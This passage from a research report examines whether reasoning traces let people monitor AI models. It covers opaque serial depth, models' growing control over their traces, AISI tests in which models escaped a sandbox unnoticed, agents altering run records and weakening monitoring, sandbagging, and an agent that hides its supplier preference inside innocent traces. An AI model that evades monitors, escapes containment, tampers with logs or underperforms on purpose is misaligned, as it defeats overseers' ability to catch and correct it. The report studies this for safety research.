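The proof concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't show how elaborate a plan a particular model can form without writing it down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), two of whom also worked on MONA, quantify this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an intermediate step that a person can interpret, such as a written token. They calculated upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models and released a tool that does this for any neural network. Using the tool, they found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, probably have less depth than models that use all of it.

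In a simplified count that treats each layer as one step, a model with $L$ layers that runs each token through them $r$ times can take

$$D_{\text{unwritten}}\approx rL\qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{\text{written}}\approx rLT$$

successive steps without writing and with a trace of $T$ tokens. A model with 100 layers that uses them once per token gets 100 steps unwritten and up to two million with a 20,000-token trace. Running the layers twice doubles both.

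*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a related measure that outsiders could use to hold developers to a limit. Anyone who knows the architecture, training recipe and deployment plan can work out its value before training starts. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change this value. Among models with downloadable weights, it has grown slowly in recent years and mostly follows the number of layers.

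Models' ability to reason without writing out their steps has grown much faster. AISI measures it with maths problems that a model must answer without showing its working. Earlier models solved problems that would take a strong competition student at most about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes. When OpenAI released Astra, AISI cautioned that its estimate at the time might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

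Models' ability can grow quickly even when their depth grows slowly, because depth only sets a ceiling and models can use the same number of layers more efficiently. In November 2026, OpenAI linked better unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity before reinforcement learning begins. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token; at a value of 10, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and asks all the leading developers to publish how their own models compare.

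This makes unwritten plans hard to rule out. Pretraining aims to improve text prediction, so a developer can't easily give up that improvement to keep traces informative. Depth also limits only calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. The purchasing agent had to compare four combinations of rules, and a network could make these comparisons in parallel because none depends on another. A scheme in which every move depends on the office's likely reply to the previous one would be more likely to need written reasoning.

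### How well a model controls its trace

A model that has to write in order to think might still choose what to leave out. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested how well models can do this on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task added an instruction about the reasoning to an ordinary test problem, such as to avoid certain keywords or write only in lower case.

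None of the 13 models followed the instruction in more than 15.4% of traces, and the weakest followed it in 0.1%. The models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it. Telling them that a monitor was reading raised their scores only slightly. Control was somewhat higher in larger models and lower in models that thought for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in the small open model OLMo-3-7B during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

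These results did not hold for long. OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in the blog post *astra is hard to monitor*, reports how often models followed the instruction in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra followed it in 60.9% of traces, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can both increase control.

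The March study had found that reinforcement learning reduced control. The two findings concern rather different training, which may explain why they seem to conflict. OLMo is a small model that was solving maths problems. Tomek Korbak, who worked on both the March study and Astra, said that control increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with OpenAI's earlier models. The effect therefore seems to have reversed between generations.

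Trace length may also explain part of the March result, since reinforcement learning often makes traces longer and longer traces are harder to control. But Astra's shorter traces can't explain its lead, because the system card compares traces of similar length.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) suggests why recent training might teach models to control their reasoning. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary between them and the private reasoning. A model that solves maths problems alone would not learn control this way. This explanation is plausible, but it does not establish how much of Astra's increase came from this kind of training and how much from greater intelligence.

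Even Astra might struggle to control a long trace. If it has a 60.9% chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without a slip, and slips are independent, its chance falls to about 8% for 5,000 tokens and 0.005% for 20,000. Similarly, 凤凰网 reports that AISI found recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. A formatting slip doesn't necessarily reveal a plan, though, and a model that needs fewer tokens has fewer opportunities to slip.

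Low scores may also understate what a model could do. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) cites work in which a little extra training, or better prompts with examples, raised models' control over their traces. It also distinguishes adding something to a trace from suppressing something, and suppression is the ability a deceptive model would need. It treats the effect of control on monitorability as an open question. Cheng says that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its traces than any model he compared it with, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not exist yet.

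### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the tests behind the warning by Taylor and colleagues. In one experiment, AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. The monitor, like an approver in Biddulph's proposal, saw the models' actions but not their reasoning.

In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, according to 凤凰网. Earlier models did so less than 15% of the time. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. An unreleased model codenamed DERWENT escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

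Models also behave differently when they think someone is watching. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought that the evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

Awareness of being tested creates two problems for a private trace. If the agent suspects nothing in only 4 runs out of 100, a developer has very little evidence of how it behaves when unsuspecting, and a low rate of flags may be due more to the test than to the agent. The model may also stop treating the trace as private. Even if a flag has never reduced its reward, it may have read about monitoring in its training data and may write accordingly. However, AISI could measure these suspicions only because the models wrote them down.

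AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own. Google DeepMind also says that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI says the same of Astra. OpenAI reports that its agents tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained open in those cases, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that they had managed to falsify it.

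### The debate over Astra

Astra was controversial before its release in September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used recurrent depth, a design that runs the same text through some layers several times. This improves performance for a given model size, but it also lets the model do more reasoning between written tokens.

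Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Wildeford called the technique "potentially reckless". Several of the experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident, had the same fear, and said that reasoning inside the network would have greatly undermined their work.

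Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not want other developers to give up on readable reasoning in the mistaken belief that OpenAI had. He agreed that monitoring was becoming harder, but for reasons unrelated to the architecture. Korbak attributed the added difficulty to a jump in intelligence and said that OpenAI had not trained directly on the traces.

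Some critics partly accepted this answer. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project called the limited depth great news but still wanted companies to go no further. *astra is hard to monitor* remains sceptical of OpenAI's explanation, because monitorability fell more than earlier trends would suggest, and mostly in tasks where the model might have something to hide.

If Pachocki's figure is right, recurrent depth gives Astra at most a modest increase in unwritten steps, and most of the decline needs another explanation. OpenAI's November study supports the explanation that better pretraining also improves unwritten reasoning. This is worse for anyone who depends on traces than an architectural cause would be, because developers are unlikely to give up general gains in intelligence. They can, however, decide not to loop a network's layers. The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar example of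 a developer who passes up a slight gain in capability because it would make reasoning much less legible.

Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 joint statement that asked developers to measure and report monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now has developers report it to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not said publicly where the limit is.

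The system card gives some evidence that monitoring can catch plans that require long reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to solve an extra maths problem secretly during another task, a monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions always noticed. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside text about something else. It concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. That includes some serious cases, such as deliberately underperforming on a test, which OpenAI thinks it probably could not catch reliably.

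The blog post argues that the reassurance is limited, because a trace can help with a forbidden plan even when every line in it is innocent. Similarly, a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read her notebook can still use it to write down train times, as long as she never mentions the revolution.

The purchasing agent could do this easily. Even an honest agent might write out which supplier wins under each delivery limit and weighting, because an office would want to know. The agent that prefers Cedar needs the same table, and it only has to keep its preference, which takes no calculation, out of the trace.
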